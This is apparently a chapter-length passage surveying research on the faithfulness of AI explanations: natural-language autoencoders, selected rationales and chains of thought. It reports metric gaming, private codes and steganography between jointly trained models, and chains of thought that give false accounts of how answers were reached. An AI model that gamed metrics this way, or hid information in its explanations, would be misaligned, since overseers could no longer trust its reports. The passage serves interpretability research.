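Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a model can get good scores without better rationales. A text looks odd without its key words (the rationale), and so do the key words alone. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish both from whole texts and attached it to an ordinary classifier. On whole texts, the classifier worked as usual. When the detector recognized a rationale alone, the system output full confidence in the label, and when it recognized a text without its rationale, the system output zero confidence.

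The predictions and the highlighted words stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales for film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any of the three real methods scored without the trick. Although nobody is likely to build such a detector by accident, models without one have the same weakness, because a drop in confidence may come from the odd text and have little to do with the missing words.

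Rationales can mislead even under a stricter design, in which one model selects words from the text and a second model predicts the label from those words alone. *ERASER* treats such rationales as faithful by construction, because we know what the second model used. But Hsia and colleagues point out that the selecting model has access to the whole text, so it can work out the label itself and pass it on, for example by selecting a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one. The punctuation does appear in the review and is enough for the second model to predict the label, but it has nothing to do with why the review is positive or negative. This is similar to the private codes that an NLA might develop, except that this code consists of words and punctuation from the input.

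### False steps and false accounts

A chain of thought can contain a false step, or it can give a false account of how the model reached its answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, and says so, has made a false step but described the method truthfully. If a model has memorized the answer 1/4 but writes that it divided both numbers by 16, its mathematics is correct but its account is false. Checking the mathematics would reveal the student's error but would not show that the model's account is false.

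Researchers don't always distinguish a chain's correctness from its faithfulness. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, call a chain unfaithful if it is wrong but leads to the right answer, or is right but leads to a wrong one. They read 50 chains by the small model Llama 3.1 8B on each of several tasks. On one set of logic puzzles, 17 of the 23 wrong chains still ended in the right answer. On grade-school math, only 1 of the 9 wrong chains did. Much of this difference could be luck, since a puzzle with few possible answers is easier to get right by accident than a calculation.

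Li and colleagues have further evidence that the answers did not depend only on the chains. They estimated how strongly each part of the text influenced the answer, and found that wrong chains with right answers had less influence than correct chains. The wrong chains tended to leave out a fact from the question that the answer required, and the model apparently took that fact straight from the question.

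Sometimes the text itself shows that the account is false. In a problem about bananas, GPT-4o wrote the equation y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is 0. A few lines later it correctly gave y as 2 × 70 = 140, without saying that it had corrected the equation. It can't have got 140 from the equation it wrote. Arcuschin and colleagues call this a restoration error. They looked at solutions with right answers from five 2024 models. At most 0.12% of the solutions to grade-school problems had such errors, compared with 0.4% to 2.1% of those to harder competition problems. They suspect that the models had seen most of the affected problems in training.

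Miracle steps provide similar evidence. Mang and colleagues had their model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely attempts at each problem. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems where its solution had miracle steps, compared with 63% where its solution had other flaws. This suggests that the model often already had the answer available and jumped to it when its derivation failed. But this is only a correlation, and the model may have narrowed down the possibilities in some other way.

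The example of the baker's rolls shows that reading a model's steps tells us little about how it reached its answer. If the model had worked from its own first line, it would have calculated 46 − 18 = 28. It may have written 30 because a second slip cancelled the first, or because it had already worked out the answer without writing down the steps. To tell which happened, researchers have to cut off or alter the chain and see whether the answer changes, or plant a hint and see whether the model mentions it. Even a proof that passes Lean leaves this question open, because Lean checks that each step follows but doesn't check how the model found the proof.

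## Editing explanations to find which words carry the information

Researchers can find out which parts of an explanation matter by editing some of it, giving the new version to the same model that received the original, and measuring the effect. For an NLA, they give the edited explanation to the reconstructor, which stays fixed during the test, and measure how much FVE or a similar score falls. For a chain of thought, they give the edited text back to the model that wrote it and measure how often its answer changes.

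The result depends on the kind of edit. Deleting "King Sejong" from an explanation gives the reconstructor less information, so its output moves towards an average for Joseon kings. If the name is instead changed to "Napoleon", the output moves somewhere else. Either edit tests only whether the reconstructor used the words, and a false name can still help it reconstruct accurately.

### Deleting claims and paragraphs

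When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations, deleting true claims raised the reconstruction error more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy within individual texts, so readers can't reliably identify a false claim by deleting it and checking whether the error rises. The researchers regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

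The advantage of true claims may also come largely from claims about the last token. Explanations usually end with one because the warm-start prompt told Claude to finish by describing the end of the text. This part is often right even when the rest is wrong, as with "exer" in the explanation of the strength-training text.

A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *some observations about nla explanations*, measured how much this ending matters for the released Gemma-3-12B NLA. Almost all of its explanations have three short paragraphs. The first describes the kind of document, the second quotes and interprets some of the surrounding text, and the third describes the current token. Removing the first two paragraphs together harmed the reconstruction only slightly, while removing the third harmed it much more.

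This makes sense because the activation comes from that token. The post also reports that whole words were easy to reconstruct and that spaces and punctuation were hard. The word "rhythmic" narrows down what the model could be processing, but a space can appear almost anywhere. An explanation that described the last token correctly could therefore allow a fairly good reconstruction even if it was wrong about much of the text.

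The Gemma post also tests replacing paragraphs with ones from a randomly chosen explanation. This was consistently worse than removing them, so wrong content does more harm than missing content, at least when the wrong content comes from an unrelated text.

Another post, *nla thought anchors*, seems to contradict the result about final paragraphs. It used the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA on activations from grade-school math solutions and found that the first sentence of an explanation mattered most for reconstruction. But it measured importance by resampling, in which the verbalizer replaces a sentence and regenerates everything after it. The measured importance of the first sentence therefore probably includes some of the importance of the later ones. Deleting a paragraph avoids this problem because the other paragraphs stay the same.

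The choice of token may also matter. Some of the activations came from the "####" marker that precedes the answer in every solution in this dataset, so mentioning the marker gives the reconstructor no information about which problem the model was solving. At the marker, removing every mention of the final answer from the explanation hurt reconstruction more when the model went on to answer correctly than when it didn't. At the answer digit, the effect was about the same in both cases.

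### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto tested specific claims by changing each one to a false alternative and leaving the rest of the explanation alone. The explanations came from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, and a language model picked out 1,517 specific claims that seemed important. The score for each explanation was

r = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

where "cosine" measures how closely the reconstruction points in the same direction as the activation, after subtracting an average, and "floor" is the same quantity for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The unedited explanations scored 0.84.

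Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if flipping it lowered the score by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, only 2.1% of the claims were grounded, or about 32 of the 1,517. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with 0.10. The lowest threshold is just above the noise, since 95% of flips with no grounding signal moved the score by less than 0.017.

The quality of the edits made a surprising difference. The first language model Dingeto used to write them changed only the target claim in 68.4% of cases. Most of its bad edits also rewrote nearby text, which made claims look grounded about seven times as often. A second model, Gemma-4-12B, made clean edits in 99.3% of cases, and the figures above come from those edits.

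A masking test takes less compute and needs no new claims. It replaces a claim's words with neutral filler and scores the explanation again. Given one claim that the flip test counts as grounded and one that it doesn't, the masking test ranks them in the same order as the flip test 99.7% of the time.

Dingeto stresses that 2% is a lower bound. In a control experiment, appending possible topics to an explanation and ranking them by reconstruction recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test misses real dependence at a similar rate, the true share would be around 7 or 8%. This correction is rough because the control tested topics and the audit tested specific details, but it would still leave the great majority of details ungrounded.

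One likely reason is that the details aren't in the activation. Simple linear decoders, called probes, recovered specific facts from single activations with about 6% accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with about 18% for the general topic. Dingeto also checked 316 false claims whose true value was a single token, looking for that token among the model's 50 most likely next words. It was there for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the NLA reads, and for 10.1% by the model's last layers. So some of the missing details appear later in the network, but neither method found most of them at any layer.

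### Swapping every detail at once

A July 2026 LessWrong post, *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, reports what looks like the opposite result. It trained an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B and rewrote 400 explanations in two ways. One rewrite replaced all the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same category. The other kept those details and replaced the abstract content, such as the topic and style.

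| NLA | FVE before editing | Change after swapping details | Change after swapping abstract content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own, for Qwen3.6-27B | 0.413 | −0.219 | −0.072 |
| Anthropic's released NLAs | 0.712 | −0.394 | −0.103 |

Swapping the details seems to remove more than half of the reconstruction for both, though the comparison is approximate because the FVE before editing comes from a general test set. In one sample, the FVE fell by 0.89 when "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond, WA" became "Austin". It fell by only 0.003 when the author kept those names and changed "technical geospatial context" to "financial accounting scenario".

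The text did not support about 90% of the specific claims even before the rewrite, so the rewrite mostly replaced one false detail with another. The reconstruction still got much worse, so the original false details must have carried information about the activation.

### How both results can hold

The difference between the models can't be the whole explanation, because the released NLAs also did much worse after the swap. The results probably differ mainly because one test changes a single detail and the other changes all of them. Details in an explanation often point to the same thing. Suppose "Bing Maps" and "Redmond" both indicate a text about Microsoft, and the reconstructor needs only one of them. The following FVEs are invented.

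| Explanation | FVE |
|---|---|
| Both names intact | 0.70 |
| Only "Bing Maps" replaced | 0.70 |
| Only "Redmond" replaced | 0.70 |
| Both names replaced | 0.30 |

A test that flips one claim at a time would count neither name as grounded, although together they are worth 0.40.

Many small effects could also add up. To compare the two tests, we need to convert Dingeto's score into an FVE. If *c* is the cosine after subtracting the average activation, and the reconstruction has the best possible length, then the error that remains is a share 1 − *c*² of the original variance, so

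FVE = *c*²

The floor in Dingeto's audit was almost exactly zero, so the score of 0.84 is also the cosine, and squaring it gives an FVE of about 0.71. This matches the 0.712 that the LessWrong author measured on the released NLAs. Suppose an explanation contains twelve details, and flipping any one lowers the cosine by 0.019. That drop is below even the lowest threshold, so none of the twelve counts as grounded. But if the effects add up, flipping all twelve lowers the cosine to 0.612 and the FVE to about 0.37, a loss of roughly a third of the total variance.

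That is an extreme case, and I doubt it is typical. If most details had effects just under the 0.02 threshold, we might expect many to have effects slightly over it, but only 4.2% did. Overlap between the details seems a better explanation.

The replacements also differed in how much they changed the meaning. Replacing "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment" changes both a fact and the subject, even though both are technology products, whereas "Google Maps" would have changed only the fact. The names in an explanation convey much of its topic, just as the wrong king's name conveyed the right dynasty in the earlier example. That would also explain why changing "geospatial" did so little while "Bing Maps" remained.

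Dingeto attributes the score to the gist, and the LessWrong author attributes it to the named things, but they may be describing the same words. Dingeto found that masking all the content words reduced the score from 0.84 to 0.04. But content words include both "Bing Maps" and "geospatial", so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

Two further differences probably make the gap look larger than it is. The swap included quotations, and some of these may have come from the paragraph about the last token, which carried most of the information in the Gemma-3-12B explanations. A language model that rewrites every detail in an explanation may well also do unintended damage, given how much oversized edits inflated Dingeto's early figures. The post describes no check for this.

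A good way to settle this would be to take a single NLA and swap one detail, then two, then four, using both close and distant replacements. The results so far suggest that the score depends heavily on the details as a group but hardly at all on any one of them. The score is therefore little help to a reader who wants to know whether the passage really mentions Redmond, because changing only that name usually leaves the score about the same.

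### Adding a sentence that is true

Deleting and replacing claims can only test what an explanation already contains. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood added something that explanations leave out and tested its effect. The target models answered questions after a user had stated an opinion. Sood reran each question without the opinion and found that the opinion had changed the answer in 47% of trials.

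Sood then took 200 explanations from each of two released NLAs and made three longer versions of each by adding a sentence. The added sentence either correctly stated whether the user's opinion had influenced the model, stated the opposite, or was unrelated and of similar length. Reconstruction was no better with the true sentence than with the false one, and both did worse than the unrelated sentence. If the reconstructor could use information about the opinion's influence, the true sentence should have led to the best reconstruction.

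The reconstructor evidently responded to the added text, because sentences about influence changed the result more than other sentences did. But the change didn't depend on whether those sentences were true. Sood's explanation is that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting influence accurately, since doing so wouldn't have improved the reconstruction.

I think that is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The added fact may have been redundant, because on these questions a simple classifier could already predict from the words of the unedited explanations whether the opinion had changed the answer. Its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.92, which is the chance that it ranks a random case where the answer changed above one where it didn't (0.5 is guessing). The reconstructor may also have seen few sentences like the added one in training, and that sentence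 came after the description of the last token, which normally ends the explanation. Sood's conclusion that no verbalizer should be able to recover the fact under this objective therefore goes further than the evidence, since a reconstructor might learn to use such sentences if a verbalizer began to write them reliably.

Denamganaï notes a limit of both Sood's and Dingeto's audits. The audits test whether the reconstruction depends on what the explanation claims, but a human reader needs to reject false accounts that are close to the truth. A reconstructor could be sensitive to a claim that a person would misread, or vice versa.

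### Looking for hidden messages

An NLA could also pass information through features of the text that a reader wouldn't notice, such as the choice between two synonyms or the order of the points. This is called steganography. Researchers test for it by changing the wording while keeping the meaning. If the FVE drops sharply, something other than the meaning was carrying the information.

The small drops that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found after paraphrasing and translation didn't grow during training, which is reassuring because a hidden code would probably develop gradually. Shuffling the bullet points also did little harm. Dingeto ran similar tests on the released Qwen NLA.

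| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

The score depends mostly on meaning. It also depends on word order, since shuffling the words lowers it by almost two thirds. Paraphrasing lowers it by 11%, possibly because it removes a small hidden signal, but careless paraphrases that drop a detail would have the same effect.

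Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried two other rewrites, and both reduced the FVE substantially. One shortened the explanation to two or three sentences. The other made it coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. The researchers point out that both rewrites remove information, so the drop in FVE is not clear evidence of steganography.

The second rewrite removed contradictions, which should have removed some falsehoods because two contradictory claims can't both be true. Yet the reconstruction got worse. One possible reason is that contradictory guesses work as a hedge. If an explanation names Sejong in one paragraph and Jungjong in another, at least one name may be wrong, but the reconstructor can use both to aim somewhere between them. Keeping only one name removes that information. The rewrite may also have removed true statements, and the published results don't separate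 the two effects.

Dingeto also tested whether explanations work mainly by repeating the input. The reconstructor scored only 0.27 when given the original text instead of the explanation, and 0.24 when given a paraphrase of the text. Dingeto concludes that explanations carry much more information than a restatement of the input would. This reconstructor had trained on explanations, which are a different kind of writing from raw text, but Dingeto thinks this accounts for only part of the gap.

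A private code made of ordinary false claims would still pass the paraphrase and translation tests, as explained earlier.

### Cutting and corrupting chains of thought

Researchers were editing chains of thought well before NLAs existed. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used four tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, mostly with multiple-choice questions:

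- **Truncation.** Cut the chain off after some of its sentences and make the model answer at once. If it already gives its final answer, the remaining sentences weren't needed.
- **Inserted mistakes.** Replace one sentence with a version that contains an error, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.
- **Paraphrase.** Reword the beginning of the chain and let the model continue. If the answers get worse, the original wording may have carried hidden information.
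- **Filler text.** Replace the whole chain with dots. If the model does as well as with the real chain, it was benefiting from the extra computation rather than from the words.

Paraphrasing the chain of thought made little difference to accuracy, and replacing it with filler text didn't help, so its benefit seemed to come from its ordinary meaning. But how much the model depended on the chain varied widely between tasks. Seeing the chain changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three of the eight sets of questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems. On one of the easier sets, a chain could contain many errors without affecting the score much.

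These results describe models from 2023, and at least one no longer holds. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, found that several newer models do better on math problems when meaningless text separates the question from the answer. For these models, part of the benefit of a long chain of thought might come from the extra computation.

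Truncation also has a weakness. If a model can answer correctly after half of its chain, the second half may have been unnecessary, but the first half may have contained all the reasoning it needed. The test shows when the answer became available, so a chain that ends by checking its result will look partly useless even if the model would have changed its answer had the check failed.

### Testing one step at a time

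More recent studies try to measure the effect of individual steps. Researchers face the same problem here as with the names in an NLA explanation, because a chain often contains the same information twice. For example, a model may calculate a result and then check it by another method. Altering either step alone leaves the answer unchanged, even though the model may be using both.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* by altering each step in two settings. In the first, the earlier steps are intact, and the test is whether the step is necessary. In the second, the earlier steps also contain errors, and the test is whether the step is enough to support the answer without their help. The step's score is the average of the two effects:

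score = ½ ( |p(answer | context, step) − p(answer | context, altered step)| + |p(answer | altered context, step) − p(answer | altered context, altered step)| )

where p is the model's confidence in its original answer. Suppose that altering a check lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier calculation is intact, but from 0.80 to 0.20 when the calculation contains an error. The first comparison alone would suggest that the check does nothing. The combined score is ½(0.01 + 0.60), or about 0.31.

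On problems from AIME, a competition for American high-school students, an average of 2.3% of the steps by a Qwen2.5 model scored 0.7 or more. Zhao and colleagues call steps with little effect "decorative", and found that some apparent self-corrections were decorative too. But 0.7 is a high threshold. The score is the average of two effects, neither of which can exceed 1, so a step that is completely decisive in one setting and irrelevant in the other scores 0.5. The 2.3% leaves out many steps that the model may have used, so we shouldn't read it as the share of the chain that is real reasoning.

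Altered steps can also confuse a model because they are odd. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using text that the model writes itself. The researchers restart the model many times from just before a given sentence and keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of a different meaning. They then compare their final answers with those from continuations that keep the original sentence. *nla thought anchors* later applied this resampling method to explanations of activations.

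In one problem, the model has to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has when converted to binary. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first binary digit is a zero that we don't write, so the answer is 19. The model was going to answer 20 until it wrote that it could convert the number to decimal instead. That sentence had a large effect on the answer, although it contains no calculation. In general, sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier result tended to have more effect than sentences in which it calculated.

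This makes it harder to judge a chain by the share of its claims that are true. A checker would probably skip "Maybe I can convert it to decimal" because it is hardly a claim, but a wrong calculation counts as a false claim even if the model would have reached the same answer without it.

### When the answer survives a false step

The baker in the earlier example fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 18. A researcher changes the first line of a correct solution to 4 × 12 = 58 and lets the model continue. If the model answers 40, it has used the false number, since 58 − 18 = 40. Getting exactly 40 is better evidence than getting just any different answer, because an edit that only disrupted the model's reasoning would be unlikely to produce that number.

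If the model still answers 30, the final answer didn't depend on that line as written. This shows that a right answer can follow a false step, but it doesn't explain why the answer stayed the same. The model may have computed the answer before writing anything, in which case the chain had no effect on it. Or it may have used the chain closely, detected the error in that line, and corrected the product of 4 × 12 to 48.

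Sometimes the model writes that the earlier line was wrong, so the text shows that it corrected the error. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) separate these open corrections from silent ones in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They found that models recovered more often when the error was obvious and when the context contained more evidence for the right answer. These factors affected open and silent recoveries differently, which suggests that the two have different causes. A test that only counts unchanged answers would not distinguish them.

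Making the model answer immediately after the false step prevents it from writing a correction, but it can still correct the number internally. Researchers can make that harder by altering a fact that the model can't work out again, such as the result of an earlier search. If the answer still doesn't change, the model is less likely to have corrected the fact internally, though it may have found the same fact elsewhere in its context or remembered it from training.

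If altering a step in the chain of thought misleads the model into changing its answer, that step can influence the answer. But the change doesn't show that the original step was true, or that the chain of thought mentioned everything else that influenced the model. The answer could depend on every line of a written solution even if the solution leaves out the hint that led the model to choose that method.

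## Training on falsehoods and on data whose truth is known

Editing an explanation shows which words a trained reconstructor responds to, but not whether training on false text would have produced an equally good score. To find out, some researchers deliberately train models on false text, while others build artificial data from known facts so that a program can check every claim.

### A warm start on false summaries

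Zhang and Turner trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. They used the same target model, 20,000 documents and training method each time, and changed only the summaries Claude wrote for the warm start. In their main experiment, they told Claude to identify the two or three features of a passage that matter most for predicting the next words, then write something related to those features but completely false, without naming them.

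Claude mostly complied with the prompt's requirement that every statement be false. One passage advertised a workshop in Amsterdam on arpilleras, a kind of Latin American textile picture, and broke off after the word "wheat". In its summary, Claude traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century and claimed that "wheat" ended a digression about Japanese pottery. Claude still gave the passage's last word correctly, as it did in almost all of these summaries.

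| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Joint training almost closed the reconstruction gap between the two NLAs, but the normal NLA still made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. The two final FVEs alone give no reason to expect such a difference.

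The reward had some effect on truth, since the share of plausible claims rose almost ninefold in the false-start run, though unevenly. The share fell in the normal run. The two runs moved closer together but were still far apart when training stopped, so any tendency to converge on a common level of truth must have been weak.

The penalty for drifting from the warm start probably contributed, because here it kept the verbalizer close to a false way of writing. The experiment therefore tests the reward and the penalty together. Without the penalty, the false-start NLA might have moved closer to the truth or drifted into garbled text.

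### Why the sentence about Carthage disappeared

Training did stop the verbalizer from writing one kind of useless text, the sentence about destroying Carthage described earlier, within 100 steps. Zhang and Turner chose Carthage because nobody would suspect Qwen of wanting it destroyed. If the verbalizer had instead kept expressing a love of seafood, a critic could have argued that Qwen might actually like seafood.

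They then made the text harder to remove by having Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. One summary compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 training steps, 9% of the explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 out of 1,000 mentioned it, and one of those was about Carthage College.

The false claims survived because they varied with the passage. The following examples are invented.

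| Passage | Sentence added to every summary | False claim about this passage |
|---|---|---|
| Textile workshop | Carthage must be destroyed | The craft began in Portugal |
| Bank's annual report | Carthage must be destroyed | The bank was founded by monks |
| Bread recipe | Carthage must be destroyed | The dough contains no flour |

A reconstructor that receives only the sentence about Carthage can't tell the three passages apart. The false claims let it tell that one passage is about a craft, one about a bank and one about baking. Because of the length limit, training favoured text like these claims. The metaphors about Carthage contained some information about the passage, but plain wording conveyed it in fewer tokens.

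Zhang and Turner offer two hypotheses for how almost entirely false explanations can reconstruct so well. One is that a few true fragments are enough, especially the quoted last token. In a side experiment, they kept only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, and the resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 training steps. The 0.7% figure may also understate how much true information the explanations contain, because the judge counted only one or two claims per sentence. A sentence that quoted "wheat" correctly but placed it in a digression about Japanese pottery might have earned little or no credit.

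The other hypothesis is that the false claims follow a pattern the reconstructor can learn. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model that prefers a certain animal writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquires the same preference. Claude may likewise choose its falsehoods systematically, according to the passage. Both hypotheses could be right, with the last word conveying some of the information and the false claims the rest.

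Zhang and Turner's study was limited to one fairly old model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Lek and colleagues found that false claims also increased during normal training on three models, so that part of the result isn't peculiar to one run. But the false warm start has been tried only in Zhang and Turner's study, and a more capable verbalizer might return to true claims more easily. The experiment shows that the training signal permits explanations that are almost entirely false, but not that training would produce them from ordinary summaries.

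### Stories whose facts are known exactly

Zhang and Turner had to rely on a judge, and they couldn't know which facts each activation contained. Dingeto avoided both problems by training small language models from scratch on stories made from a template. A program filled the template's five slots (name, place, object, activity and ending), each from a list of 8 to 20 words. Dingeto recorded the activation after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so it couldn't contain the last two. A second set of stories, about purchases in a marketplace, had a similar design.

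Dingeto then trained a small NLA on these activations. The warm-start descriptions were true, unlike those in Zhang and Turner's experiment, but they described the whole story. The verbalizer therefore also learned to state an activity and an ending, which it could only guess.

In every run, the NLA filled all five slots and scored between 0.71 and 0.86 on the flip test's scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One explanation with an especially high score, 0.94, was for a story about Mia, who is in a forest with a compass.

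| Slot | Story | Explanation | Drop in score when the word is changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity (not yet mentioned) | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending (not yet mentioned) | bead | shell | 0.00 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the reconstructor relied on three false claims and did not rely on the only true one. The word "paint" had the largest effect, although the story had not yet mentioned any activity. The word can't have reported information about the activity from the activation, so the verbalizer must have used it to convey something else.

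The activation often contained the true facts. In the marketplace stories, a simple probe could recover some slots from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. By contrast, most of the details missing from the released Qwen NLA's explanations did not seem to be in the activation.

Dingeto found private codes in all five runs with standard training, three on the first set of stories and two on the marketplace. The sign of a code was a gap between the share of claims that the reconstructor relied on and the share that were true. These gaps ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. Since every claim that the reconstructor relies on is either true or false,

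share relied on and false ≥ share relied on − share true

The gap is therefore the minimum share of claims that are false and affect the reconstruction. If the reconstructor relies on 90% of the claims in a slot and 10% of the slot's claims are true, that share is at least 80%.

### Replacing the reconstructor

Dingeto trained another reconstructor that never received the pair's explanations, and repeated the test of changing one word at a time. The aim was to separate private codes from false claims that would help any reader, such as the name of the wrong Joseon king.

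On the slots with codes, the original reconstructor had relied on 53% to 89% of the claims, while the independent one relied on only 8% to 23%. The independent reconstructor still relied on true claims. This rules out the simplest objection, that it was just worse at reconstruction, because it should then have relied less on true claims too. The result also held for a reconstructor trained on descriptions with different phrasing and a different order of slots.

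The independent reconstructor doesn't know about conventions in the explanations, such as always swapping Monday and Tuesday. The relabelling proof showed that such a convention can score well, and these runs show that training can produce one even after a truthful warm start.

They don't show how often this happens in NLAs for large models. A code for 12 places is much easier to learn than one for all the claims an English explanation might contain. But Dingeto found a similar gap with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. At the lowest threshold, the reconstructor relied on 48% of the context words the explanations named, but only 6% of those words had occurred in the preceding text. That gap alone doesn't show that there is a private code, because some of the false words may have been useful to any reader. Dingeto's remedy changes how the target model itself is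 trained.

Denamganaï tested an independent reconstructor on two NLAs that Anthropic released. The reconstructors had to help pick the true account of a conversation from several similar false ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another family of NLAs did no worse than the one trained with the verbalizer. For Gemma-3-12B, the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer did better when the true account appeared in its original wording, which suggests that the two share some private conventions. But even this reconstructor had trouble with the task, so private conventions don't explain most of the failure.

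The same kind of swap could help decide between Zhang and Turner's hypotheses. A researcher would take explanations from the NLA with the false warm start and give them to the reconstructor from the normal run. If the correct last words carry most of the information, the reconstruction should remain fairly good. If reconstruction depends on the reconstructor having learned which falsehoods Claude tends to write for which passages, it should get much worse.

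### A selector that signals the label

Researchers had seen joint training produce such codes in the selected rationales described earlier. In that setup, a selector picks words from a text, a predictor works out the label from those words, and both models learn from the accuracy of the prediction. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* points out that even a word's position can signal the label. For example, the selector could pick the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one.

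The study found signs of a similar code in reviews of how beers look. The selector tended to choose colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color" in a positive review and "yellow" in a negative one. Most of these reviews mention a colour, so the two models could use different colours to signal each label. The code didn't carry over well to new reviews, where accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text.

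Another selector had an even better opportunity to signal the label, because it first predicted the label from the whole review and then chose the words. In one negative review, which compared the beer to swamp water, it chose a full stop followed by "looks", and the word "no" twice. The table shows results for a larger set of reviews, with each selector highlighting about 10% of the words. Precision is the share of highlighted words that came from passages people had marked as about appearance.

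| Selector | Accuracy of the predictor | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses words directly | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Predicts the label first | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Predicts the label first, with a check on the remaining words | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Training rewarded the first two selectors for accurate predictions on the same reviews. Letting the selector predict the label first raised accuracy by 5 percentage points but lowered precision by almost 18. Rewarding accuracy therefore doesn't ensure that the selected words are the reason for the label, because words that merely signal the label earn the same reward.

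The check in the last row uses a third model, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. The selector loses reward when this model succeeds. If the selector chooses only a full stop from the negative review, "swamp water" remains among the other words, and the third model can use it to predict the label. This check restored most of the lost precision with little loss of accuracy. It would be hard to use for an NLA, because the verbalizer writes new text, so there are no unselected words to test.

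### Reasoning copied from the wrong problem

In the studies of NLAs and rationales, a second model learned to interpret the false or meaningless text. A chain of thought involves no second model, since the model that writes it also gives the answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes, to test whether the steps in a chain of thought have to be true.

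Each training example contained a maze and a reasoning trace, followed by a correct path. The trace recorded the squares that A*, a standard search algorithm, had examined on its way to the goal, so a program could check every step. For the corrupted version, the researchers gave each maze a trace from a different maze and changed nothing else, so each model still learned from 500,000 mazes with correct paths.

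The researchers trained separate models on each of two kinds of maze. The percentages in brackets are the share of correct paths that came with a valid trace.

| Training data | Correct paths, mazes without loops | Correct paths, mazes with randomly placed walls |
|---|---|---|
| Paths without traces | 10.0% | not listed |
| Correct traces | 79.9% (97.7%) | 56.2% (81.1%) |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% (0%) | 89.1% (0%) |

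The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they found more correct paths than the models trained on real traces. They can't have copied the path from the trace they wrote, because that trace described a different maze.

*Position* (2025), a related paper from the same group, suggests that models may benefit from a consistent pattern in the traces, whatever the traces mean. This fits the results of an experiment with 50,000 mazes, in which swapping a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose again as that share approached 100%.

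Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further by rewarding correct paths. On mazes with randomly placed walls, the accuracy of the model that had learned from real traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On mazes without loops, accuracy rose to 89.6% and almost all the traces remained valid. Rewarding only the answer can therefore make the written steps much less accurate, but doesn't always.

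### When the content of the steps matters

The result for swapped traces does not hold for every task. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using artificial math problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained their models on problems with up to 15 operations.

| Training traces | Accuracy on problems with up to 15 operations | Accuracy at 15 operations | Accuracy at 23 operations |
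|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |

A model that always answers zero would get about 15% right, so the model trained on swapped traces had almost no ability to solve the longest problems. Its 81.7% came mostly from short ones. It also did slightly worse than the model trained without traces, whereas in the mazes, swapped traces were far better than none. The content of the steps evidently mattered on the harder math problems.

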